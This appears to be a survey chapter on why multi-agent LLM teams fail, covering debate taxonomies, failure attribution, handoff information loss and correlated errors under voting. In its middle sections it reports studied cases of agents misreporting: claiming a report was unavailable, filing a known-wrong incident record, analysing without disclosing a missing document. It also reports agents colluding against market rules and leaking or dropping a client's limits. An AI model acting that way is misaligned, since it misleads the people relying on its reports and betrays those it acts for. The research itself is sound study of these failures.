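In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates between agents on subjects including finance, medicine, ethics and coding. They built a taxonomy from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Language models did most of the sorting. To check the taxonomy, three people described the errors in 200 debates without seeing it, and 93% of those errors fitted one of its detailed types.

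Unlike MAST, this taxonomy records when each error begins. Faulty reasoning was most common in the first round. Consensus errors, such as agreeing before anyone had checked the evidence, increased in the second round, when agents had seen each other's answers. In later rounds, agents more often failed to recover from an earlier mistake.

Pitre and colleagues also had a model label 500 successful debates without showing it the outcomes. At least one error occurred in 91% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Premature consensus occurred in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones, and failure to recover from a mistake occurred in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. The recovery comparison is partly circular, since a debate that contains a mistake and still ends with the wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition.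 The result for reasoning errors is more informative because it suggests that failed debates did not simply start with worse reasoning.

Looking mainly at failures can make debate seem more harmful than it was. Across the datasets, the majority started wrong and stayed wrong in 40.6% of debates, went from wrong to right in 20.7%, and went from right to wrong in 3.6%. Debates corrected a wrong majority nearly six times as often as they overturned a correct one, although some corrections may have come from the extra reasoning and searching that later rounds allowed.

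Pitre and colleagues found that increasing teams from three agents to seven made reasoning errors rarer, but groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer, and the overall failure rate did not fall significantly. Letting agents retrieve documents cut failures on two question sets from 74.6% to 36.4%. Missing facts had hurt these teams more than any organisational feature the study varied.

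The debating agents ran on open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, all from 2025 or earlier. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about newer models. It examines more than 2,500 runs with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. No agent could do the whole task alone. Each had its own documents, tools and instructions, and acted for its own person or organisation, whose interests might align or conflict with those of the others.

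Their taxonomy has 20 failure modes in four categories: finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, checking claims, and acting faithfully for one's own side. The last category has no counterpart in MAST, which assumes that all agents work towards one goal. Its failures include revealing a client's private limits to the other side and colluding against the rules of a market. Whether a behaviour is a failure can depend on the setting, since a negotiator may be right to withhold a fact that a teammate should share.

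These models still have several familiar problems. Lead agents often contacted nobody unless the task named the colleague who held the missing documents, even though a directory listed every colleague. One lead reported that an expert's report had "not been provided" when another agent had it and would have received a request within seconds. Leads also submitted work before colleagues had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. In some groups, agents kept sending each other the same questions and never submitted anything.

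Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent consulted a source to check another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes reran calculations. In some scenarios only one agent could reach the web, so the others could not check the source themselves. But agents also failed to act on contradictions they had noticed. In a simulated security incident, an analyst told the lead that it had isolated the wrong machine, and named the right one. The lead refused to change its decision, and the analyst then entered the wrong machine in the official record while naming the right one in the accompanying text.

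These results don't show whether failures have become rarer. Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose problems, and state that their claims concern which failures occur, not how often. They also ran each company's models mostly in that company's own software, so a difference between two models could come from the models or the software. Stronger models can evidently still misjudge what other agents know, at least when agents can't see each other's files. A team of copies of one model sharing a folder would avoid some of these errors.

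### Locating the decisive error

To repair a team, a developer needs to know which step to change. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps as they were, and let the later steps follow from the correction. Call the new run τ′. The error is decisive if

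Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

The rule gives odd answers in simple cases. Suppose a planner for the maths library forgets to specify how functions should treat missing values, and a tester later fails to notice the inconsistent results. Correcting either mistake would prevent the failure, so both are decisive, but the rule attributes the failure to the planner alone because its mistake came first. Now suppose two functions contain unrelated bugs and the library must pass every test. Correcting either bug alone leaves the library failing, so neither error is decisive. *DCFA* (2026), a method for finding the errors behind a failure, handles the second case by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most, which requires a measure of partial success.

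Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems and had three experts identify the agent and step responsible for each failure. The work took 84 hours, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers. Language models did much worse, with the best method naming the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On runs of Magentic-One, the only hand-designed team in the set, the best result for steps was under 9%. Naming the agent is easier partly because each agent may act many times. A method can therefore choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

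The low scores may result as much from how the question is posed as from the models' limitations. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 runs, without a prescribed view of the right strategy. They disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one might expect a team to search the web first, while another saw nothing wrong with starting from code. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks marked reasonable answers as wrong, and reports that models sampled several times could identify many of the steps the experts had chosen. Allowing several guesses and accepting several answers both make the task easier, so this result doesn't show that a model can find the one step a developer should fix, and there may be no such step.

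The experts agreed less than the MAST annotators, whose labels reached a κ of 0.88. This is partly because the MAST annotators had negotiated their definitions and the experts had not. It is also easier to recognise that a team never checked its answer than to decide which of a hundred steps caused the failure.

Running the experiment in the definition would replace some of this judgement with evidence. *ReCast* (2026) defines the decisive error by restarting the team from the corrected step. But a single restart can mislead, because language models vary from run to run. If the team would succeed in 40% of restarts from the same point without any correction, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction mattered. A developer would have to restart the team many times both with and without the correction, for every suspected step.

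## Information lost when work passes between agents

In a handoff, one agent passes work to another with a description of the work's current state. The description is nearly always shorter than the work, so the second agent has to continue without some of the information the first one had.

For this reason, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in 2025 against dividing coding tasks among several agents. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Cognition co-founder Walden Yan, compares the practice to a game of telephone. Its example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player taps the screen to steer a bird through gaps between pipes.

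### One handoff, step by step

Suppose one agent builds the pipes and a second agent then adds the bird. The first agent tries gaps 150 pixels tall, finds the game too easy and settles on 100. By the time it finishes, its context contains dozens of choices like this one. It writes to the second agent: "The pipes and collision detection work and pass their tests. Please add the bird."

The second agent infers that it can design the bird freely. It makes each tap lift the bird by 120 pixels, which looks right on an empty screen, and its tests pass too. In the finished game, a tap inside a gap sends the bird into the upper pipe. The first agent never mentioned the height of the gaps, and it had no easy way to tell which of its dozens of choices the bird's design would depend on.

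Here the first agent omitted the number. The same fault could have arisen if someone had shortened the first agent's full account, or if the second agent had received the number and ignored it. A third agent could also have changed the gaps after the first agent sent the right number. The player would see the same broken game in each case, but a more detailed message would fix only the omission.

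In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 242 recorded MAST runs labelled as inter-agent misalignment and found 39 (16%) in which one agent clearly failed to take account of what another knew or believed. In one, a coder put a full clock time in a scheduling field that accepts only an hour, and the tester tested the schedule without checking the format. The 16% is a rough estimate, and the true share could be higher because Ishfaq and Melo set aside runs with more than one plausible explanation.

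### Facts that nobody mentions

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested omission directly in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions modelled on experiments in social psychology. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All four know seven facts that make the correct destination, a hill, look worse than the alternatives. Each agent also has one fact that the others lack. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these two facts rule out the bridge, and the other two agents' facts rule out the tunnel to East Town.

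When the facts were split among agents, groups across 15 models chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. To find out whether the groups failed to share facts or failed to combine them, Li and colleagues put everything each agent knew into its first message in 18 of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shows that these agents could combine the facts but had mostly not shared them.

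Making agents share facts through a short procedure worked better than telling them to share everything. On three tasks, the instruction raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7%, while a single agent with all the facts reached 73.3%. In the procedure, each agent had two rounds to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence before voting. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% accuracy on the 18 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 72.7%.

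The 30.1% comes from deliberately difficult tasks, so it does not show how often ordinary teams fail. The facts that every agent has are chosen to point to the wrong answer, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs. Li and colleagues also kept most of the tasks because agents got them wrong before discussion. Human groups struggled too, scoring 38.5% on three of the tasks, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but Shekkizhar and colleagues saw omissions with much newer ones. When their agents delegated work, they sometimes dropped or changed a client's price ceiling, or left out a required approval.

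In *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), missing information was at least as much of a problem as poor reasoning, although the paper's conclusion appears to contradict HiddenBench. The paper divided the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents. It concludes that agents exchange information actively but can't combine it. The most common failure, in 37.2% of the runs analysed, was submitting an answer too early. One agent did so after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents. In 28.6% of runs, agents had received all the data and still computed the wrong answer, in one case 619 instead of 620.

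The two benchmarks also differ in how much work it takes to combine the information. The conclusion is obvious once someone has mentioned both the river and the dam, but merging a hundred pieces of a list gives many chances for error. In an experiment in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), an agent received a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and had to look up one entry. It answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it could use eight times as many reasoning tokens.

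### Sending conclusions instead of evidence

An agent can also report its conclusion accurately but omit the important fact behind it. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. Both types are equally likely. Each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the order and delivery match, so they learn nothing from exchanging estimates. They could find out whether the two match by exchanging the connector types instead.

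Chu and Shen measure this loss as

lowest expected error from the reports − lowest expected error from all the evidence,

where the error is the logarithmic penalty for giving the true outcome a low probability. In the connector example the loss is log 2 − 0, or one bit, which is all the information in a yes-or-no answer. On 60 harder matching problems, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers, and forwarding the product details gave 60. If the agents' observations are independent once the true answer is fixed, as with several noisy sensors on one machine, their estimates lose nothing. Voting, then, suits questions on which every agent has its own evidence about the whole answer, and fails when each holds one part of it.

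Asking a question first can make the message much shorter. If one agent has a table of K yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry it needs, then without a question the first must send about K bits to be reliable. With a question, the exchange takes

⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1

bits, which is 7 instead of 64 for a table of 64 entries. When Chu and Shen limited messages to 64 tokens, agents that asked first were right in all 100 cases, and those that sent what fitted were right in 74. The advantage disappeared when the sender could compress the whole table into one message.

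In the Flappy Bird example, the second agent could have got the missing information by asking one question about the height of the gaps. But it would first have had to realise that the height mattered, and Li and colleagues found that agents rarely look for facts that other agents might have.

### Summaries of summaries

An agent handing over work can write down only what it has worked out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small text games whose rules agents had to discover. One game shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player has to find out that two of the lamps show the correct dial settings. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and agents that receive them nearly always win.

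Liu compared a single agent that played each game eight times and remembered everything with chains of eight agents that each played once. The table gives average scores out of 5 over the last four plays, for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where the chain lost most.

| What the player has from earlier plays | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own memory of all of them | 4.24 |
| The full record, read by a new agent | 4.29 |
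| A 300-character note, written from the full record | 3.47 |
| A 300-character note, written from the last note and one play | 1.65 |

The total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 points, which splits into

(4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82.

Changing the agent lost no points, while compressing the record once lost 0.82. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note instead of from the full record. Choosing the ten worst games probably exaggerates this effect, since some of them will just have had unlucky chains of notes. Across all 56 games, writing each note from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or 61%.

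According to Liu, information is lost because some rules become clear only after several plays. An agent that sees a lamp change and can't tell why leaves the observation out of its note, so a later agent that sees something similar has nothing to compare it with. Asking for a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open ideas did not help (1.57 points). Notes of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because they had room for observations that no agent could explain yet. The chain lost almost nothing in games that the model could solve within two plays.

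In these games, only the note remains from earlier plays, whereas a coding agent also leaves its files behind. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 software repairs and had a second agent take over. The table shows the results when both agents ran on the same Qwen model. An event is one action or one tool result.

| What the second agent receives | Median events | Median prompt tokens | Solved |
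|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Files and the full record | 41 | 0.81 million | 52.5% |
| Files and free-form notes | 53 | 0.60 million | 51.4% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 | 0.66 million | 50.8% |

Without an account of the earlier work, the second agent needed about twice as many events but solved only slightly fewer tasks, so most of the loss was effort spent on the re-exploration described earlier. The files were least adequate when the handoff came after a failed test and a first attempt at a fix, because they don't show what the first agent had tried or why. At that point, an account of the earlier work raised the share of solved tasks by up to 12.9 percentage points.

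### What the receiver does with a message

A fixed workflow may have no channel between the agent that has a fact and the agent that needs it. In *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a travel-planning team in which one agent finds a flight with a stop in a third country. The agent that checks visas never receives this detail, so the itinerary leaves out a transit visa.

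Adding a link between agents can also do harm, because the receiver may replace a correct answer with the sender's mistaken conclusion. *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) tracked agents' reasoning across rounds and found that messages from other agents supply missing information but can weaken an agent's own reasoning. Gong and colleagues' system therefore runs the original workflow, adds one link, reruns the affected agents and decides which answer to keep. This raised scores by 8.0% on web tasks and by an average of 5.7% on four other benchmarks, at 1.25 to 1.44 times the cost.

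An agent that receives incomplete information may also guess at what is missing. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, lead agents sometimes asked another agent to analyse a document that only the lead had. Some agents replied that they didn't have the document, but others based their analysis on assumptions and didn't say it was missing.

Information is sometimes missing before agents pass work to each other. Of the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues classified, 715 involved agents failing to find relevant evidence or matching it to the wrong question, and 300 involved an agent ignoring relevant evidence or not passing it on.

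### Situations that look the same

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, works out when missing information makes it impossible for an agent to act correctly. Suppose an agent joins the maths library project and finds only the message "We have settled how functions treat missing values." The team may have decided that functions should skip missing values or that they should return an error. The agent's context is the same in both cases, so its choice of function can't depend on which decision the team made, and any function it writes will be wrong in at least one case. A more capable model would face the same problem, because the agent needs the decision itself, from a teammate or a file.

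An agent can always act validly if and only if, for every context it might have, at least one action is valid in all the situations that could produce that context. For example, an agent that knows only that some of the team's test runs are left can safely use one, but not five, because fewer than five may be left.

If k situations look the same to an agent and no action is valid in more than one of them, its chances of success in them add up to at most 1. Its chance is therefore at most 1/k in at least one of the situations, even if it chooses at random.

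Heng tested whether an agent could name the current version of a shared setting, using 40 logs in which three teams changed, undid and restored it. The agent was right every time when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three versions were equally possible, and the agent was right in 12 to 17 of the 40 cases. Accuracy stayed close to chance with more reasoning, a second agent as verifier, or a vote over five answers. Adding one sentence that named the current version restored accuracy to 40 out of 40.

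Because Heng built the logs so that the hidden event could not be inferred, the result confirms the theorem but doesn't show how often real teams are in this position. A repeat with Claude Haiku 5.5 is more informative about behaviour, because in 76 of 80 cases the model answered as if the hidden event had changed nothing. An agent that receives an incomplete handoff may likewise continue confidently with outdated information.

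The theorem doesn't account for the groups' failures in HiddenBench. Messages can't supply a fact that nobody on the team has, but these groups had every fact between them, and any agent could have asked its teammates for the ones it lacked.

### State that changes, and state that nobody controls

A message can also be correct and complete when it arrives but wrong by the time the agent acts on it. In simulated phone-support conversations, Heng changed facts after the agent had read them. The agent acted on the old information in all 10 cases, even with ordinary checks on each action. The remedy was to record the version of everything the agent had relied on and reject the action if any of it had changed. This goes further than Cursor's check, which covered only the file an agent wanted to update. For example, an agent might order steel based on a price it read five steps earlier, and checking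 only the order file would not reveal that the price had changed.

In other conversations, Heng secretly undid a change the agent had already made. The agent treated the job as done and scored 0.07 out of 1 on average. When the software alerted the agent that the change no longer held, the agent redid the work and scored 1.00 in all 15 runs. Heng introduced these faults deliberately, so how often they occur in practice is unknown.

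Agents can exceed a shared limit even when they have up-to-date information. One team exceeded its shared limit of 20 commands in all five runs, and in four of another five when every agent could see the current count. Seeing the count lowered the median from 70 commands to 29. Software that refused the twenty-first command kept the team within the limit, as did separate quotas of 14 and 6. Heng concludes that a shared limit needs an owner. With only five runs per condition, it's hard to tell whether the agents failed to coordinate or just paid too little attention to the count.

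Finally, parts can agree in pairs and still not fit together. If one check requires A = B, another B = C and a third A ≠ C, any two can hold, but not all three. Heng had agents match terms between several vocabularies, where a chain of plausible matches can equate "author" with "author of a paper". One agent with a full view left no conflicts in 40 tasks. Agents that each saw one pair of vocabularies left conflicts in nine tasks, and checking each pair caught none of them. With a check of the whole network, the agents resolved all the conflicts by deleting 47 matches, which slightly lowered overall accuracy.

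### What the remedies cost

Passing on the full record avoids both omission and compression. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, it made the second agent's first prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for notes. One successor can manage that, but if twenty agents each read records of that length from the other nineteen, each would start with about 1.65 million characters, or roughly 400,000 tokens.

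Full records also can't prevent conflicts between agents that work at the same time. If one agent builds the pipes while another builds the bird, the first may not have recorded its choice of a 100-pixel gap by the time the second needs it. The agents would have to agree on the gap's height before they start, or one would have to wait for the other.

A shared folder lets agents keep the full record without all of them reading it. Liu recommends storing the record there and giving it to the agent that writes the next summary, so only that agent needs room for it in its context. But agents still have to know what to look for. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu and colleagues found that a shared file system was not the best way to communicate for any of the three models. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate was 31.5% with shared files and 40.4% when agents sent messages to everyone.

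Software can sometimes work out which facts an agent needs. Heng's procedure starts with few fields and adds one whenever two situations that require different decisions look the same. In simulated purchasing projects, it prevented every invalid purchase at 28% of the cost of sharing all fields. Those projects were small enough for a program to examine every possible situation, which is not feasible for most software projects.

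The most direct way to avoid conflicting edits is to let one agent make all of them while the others research, test or review. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* compares Cognition's argument with Anthropic's account of its research system and concludes that systems that mainly read are easier to build than those that mainly write. In the Flappy Bird example, a single writer would have chosen both the gap and the jump. But it would still depend on the other agents' reports, which can leave things out.

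Letting only one agent write also limits the speedup. If editing would take 40% of one agent's time, Amdahl's law caps the team at 2.5 times the speed of one agent, however many others assist. For a research report where writing takes 5% of the time, the cap is 20 times. Carlini's and Cursor's teams avoided this limit by letting many agents edit at once.

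## Checking work and the errors that copies share

An agent with complete and current information can still make a mistake, and agents that build on its work inherit the mistake unless somebody catches it first.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has m steps, each step is correct with probability a, errors are independent, and a single error spoils the result. The chance of success is then

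a^m.

If each of ten steps is 95% reliable, all ten succeed 60% of the time. If checks catch and repair 80% of the errors before the next step begins, each step becomes 99% reliable and the chance that all ten succeed rises to 90%. Over 100 steps, 99% reliability per step gives a 37% chance that all succeed.

The formula applies to single agents as well as teams, and it often underestimates the chance of success. An agent may notice an early mistake when a later step fails and go back to fix it. Errors also tend to cluster in hard tasks. If steps never fail on half of all tasks and fail 10% of the time on the other half, the average step still succeeds 95% of the time, but a ten-step task succeeds 67% of the time instead of 60%.

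### What checks cost

If each step takes three minutes and each check takes one, ten steps take 40 minutes instead of 30, not counting repairs. Checks also reject good work. If each of the ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct, a checker that flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct steps will make on average 0.4 justified rejections and 0.95 mistaken ones. After a mistaken rejection, an agent has to redo correct work and may make it worse.

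Adding checkers doesn't remove the trade-off between passing bad work and rejecting good work. Suppose three checkers judge independently, and each approves 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. If all three must approve, less than 1% of bad work passes, but only 73% of good work does. If one approval is enough, nearly all good work passes, along with 49% of bad work. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested such rules on panels of language models. Setting the number of required approvals according to the seriousness of each kind of mistake reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for errors that the models shared increased the reduction to 16%.

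A single checker can also become a serial stage. On the maths library, a checker that takes one minute per function can keep up with three agents that each take three minutes per function, but a fourth agent would only lengthen the queue.

### Error amplification in Kim and colleagues' study

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralized teams. They attribute the low figure for centralized teams to the orchestrator, which checks the workers' output before combining it.

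The 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many tasks. That would be impossible, because single agents already failed 53.4% of tasks. The factor is an estimate, based on the tokens in recorded runs, of how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level factor,

team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate,

which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones. The two measures can differ this much because a run with a great deal of wasted work still counts as one failed task, or as none if the team succeeds in the end.

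Trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success once the regression included other factors (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate had a p-value of 0.022, but this was not significant after correcting for the 19 coefficients tested. Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement the same amplification value across all models and benchmarks, so the regression can't easily separate amplification from other differences between the arrangements. This makes it a weak test, and the result doesn't show that unchecked errors are harmless.

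The independent teams were also an extreme case because they had no checks. And an orchestrator plans and assigns the work as well as checking it.

The study's rates for particular errors are easier to interpret. Agents failed to use a fact established earlier at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. Accumulated calculation errors fell much less, from 23.2% to 18.3%. One possible reason is that an orchestrator can easily see when a worker has left out a fact, but is likely to make the same calculation errors as a worker running on the same model. The centralized teams took more than twice as many turns as the independent ones.

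### Majority voting

A team can vote even when nobody knows how to verify an answer. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, gives the case for doing so. If n voters (an odd number) are each right with probability p, independently of each other, the majority is right with probability

the sum, over every k above n/2, of C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above one half, this approaches certainty as n grows. Five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority 84% of the time.

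Now suppose that half the time all five agents share a single answer. The majority is then right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 84% = 77% of the time. Even an unlimited number of agents would reach only 85%, because half the time they would be no more accurate than one agent.

Statisticians often express this as an effective number of voters,

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between voters' errors. However large n becomes, the result never exceeds 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten independent ones. The formula describes how much the vote share varies, which is not quite the same as accuracy. *Odds Law* also proves that a large majority still converges on the truth if the voters' shared influences never make them more likely to be wrong than right. Voting fails on questions where most of the agents have the same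 misconception.

### Shared errors within one model

Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, programs, and answers that might be popular misconceptions. They assumed that each verdict depended on a hidden score, partly shared by all voters and partly individual, and estimated how strongly these scores were correlated. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. Taking the majority verdict of three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

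For pairs from different model families, the correlation was about 0.6. In Li and Hai's simplest model, an unlimited number of voters who are each right with probability p still err with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 14%, compared with 20% for one voter.

Many errors persist when a question is presented differently. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) gave twelve models the same multiple-choice questions eight times, with the options in different orders. Depending on the model, 12% to 27% of questions received the same wrong answer all eight times. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) took 25 answers per question from each of five models and found no voting method that consistently outperformed a single answer. Raising the temperature, which makes a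 model's choice of words more random, changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

Resampling is a harsh test of copies because every sample starts from the same prompt, while members of a team usually have different contexts. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers at council meetings in three ways, each with different examples or a different selection of the recording. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and the majority answer was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any method alone. A copy with different information can therefore be a useful check, although each method shared most of its errors with at least one other.

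Discussion can make copies' answers more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small model answer questions, then revise their answers after reading each other's. By the effective-number formula, the debating teams were equivalent to at most about 1.2 different agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on maths problems. The formula also counts agreement on right answers, so a low number isn't always bad. But on the maths problems, copies that reread only their own answers gained 18.2 points of accuracy, while copies that debated gained 16.4, so most of the benefit of debate apparently came from making a second attempt.

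### Shared errors across models

Running the agents on different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These models make fewer errors, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

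*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which, and with so many models, some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

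Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation of their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, while Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

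Agreement between different models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used other models' answers to choose among twelve attempts by one strong model. On the benchmark with the largest gain of the seven tested, picking the answer that different models agreed on scored 56.7%, compared with 36.7% for a vote among the twelve attempts and 30.0% for a single model acting as verifier.

The conflicting results may partly depend on how many plausible wrong answers a question has. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied maths problems where a model's most common answer was wrong. On one benchmark, that answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong responses. On AIME, a harder competition, it made up 20% to 63%. When wrong answers vary widely, two different models are unlikely to agree unless they are right. Agreement is much weaker evidence of a correct answer on a multiple-choice question with one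 tempting wrong option.

### A reliability claim that assumes independence

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) argue that voting can reduce errors to 3.4 per million, a standard from manufacturing. Their system, from the AI company Lyzr, splits work into small actions, has five agents perform each one, and brings in as many as eight more if the vote is close. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, thirteen agents produce a wrong majority about once per million actions.

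Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors. They assume that all agents share one outcome with probability ρ and are independent otherwise, which gives an error rate of

(1 − ρ) × (error rate with independent agents) + ρp,

where p is one agent's error rate. They report a correlation of 0.08 between different model families. With p = 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the target. With one model at varied temperatures, for which they report a correlation of 0.18, it is 9,000 per million.

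They nevertheless conclude that eleven agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. By their formulas, eleven agents would miss the target even with no correlation, making 5.8 errors per million. Thirteen agents could tolerate a correlation of at most 0.00005. The mistake seems to be that their expression for the highest tolerable correlation gives 1 minus that value.

Adding agents when the vote is close doesn't solve the problem either, because a mistake that all five agents share produces no disagreement. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct such systematic errors. Ruling out an error rate above 3.4 per million with 95% confidence would also require checking nearly 900,000 actions, even if none of them contained an error.

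Voting can still be worthwhile. If the reported correlation of 0.08 is right, the formula gives an error rate of roughly 0.4%, which is far better than 5%. But most of the other studies found much higher correlations, though they used different tasks and measures.

### How tasks differ in the cost of checking

| Work | Available check | Cost | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program that checks every step | Computer time, once an agent has written the proof in a formal language | Whether the theorem says what people meant |
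| Code with tests | Running the tests | Seconds to hours, plus the work of writing tests | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Research report | Reading the sources | Grows with the number of claims | Important sources that the team never found |
| Judgement call | The eventual outcome, if there is one | A wait of months or years | Whether a good outcome was luck |

A proof checker doesn't share a language model's misconceptions, so a hundred copies can attempt the same proof, and a wrong one won't be accepted just because most of them agree on it. If each of ten attempts independently has a 10% chance of being right, at least one is right about 65% of the time, and the checker will find it. In a simple majority vote, a single correct attempt would lose to nine wrong ones that agreed.

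Tests offer much the same advantage for code, but they can only catch errors in what they cover, and coverage was poor for the chess program in MAST. If copies of the same model write both the program and its tests, both can contain the same misreading of the specification. Carlini's comparison with GCC avoided this problem because people had developed GCC separately.

An agent can check a claim in a research report by opening the cited source and seeing whether it supports the claim. At two minutes per claim, a report with 60 claims takes two hours to check. Several agents can easily share this work because the claims are mostly separate. Finding what the report leaves out is harder and may require repeating much of the search. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents may not do even the easier job of checking claims against sources unless prompted.

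Judgement calls, such as choosing a product strategy or forecasting an election, have no check that is both quick and decisive. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But surprises affect human forecasters too, so they probably don't explain the whole difference.

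### External checks and second opinions

Bayes' rule gives the value of a check. The odds that an answer is right, after a checker approves it, are

earlier odds × (chance of approving a right answer / chance of approving a wrong one).

Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right. A copy that makes exactly the same mistakes as the author approves right and wrong answers equally often, so its approval leaves the chance at 80%. Suppose instead that the copy shares the author's view half the time and otherwise judges independently with 80% accuracy. It then approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and its approval raises the chance from 80% to 86%. If a test passes every right answer and catches 80% of wrong ones, passing it raises the chance from 80% to 95%.

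A model's own accuracy also limits how well it can judge others. Kim, Garg and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to mark other models' answers. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They underrated stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong when they would have answered differently. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) makes a similar point in its title, and adds that a verifier can choose a correct answer that appears only once, whereas a vote never can.

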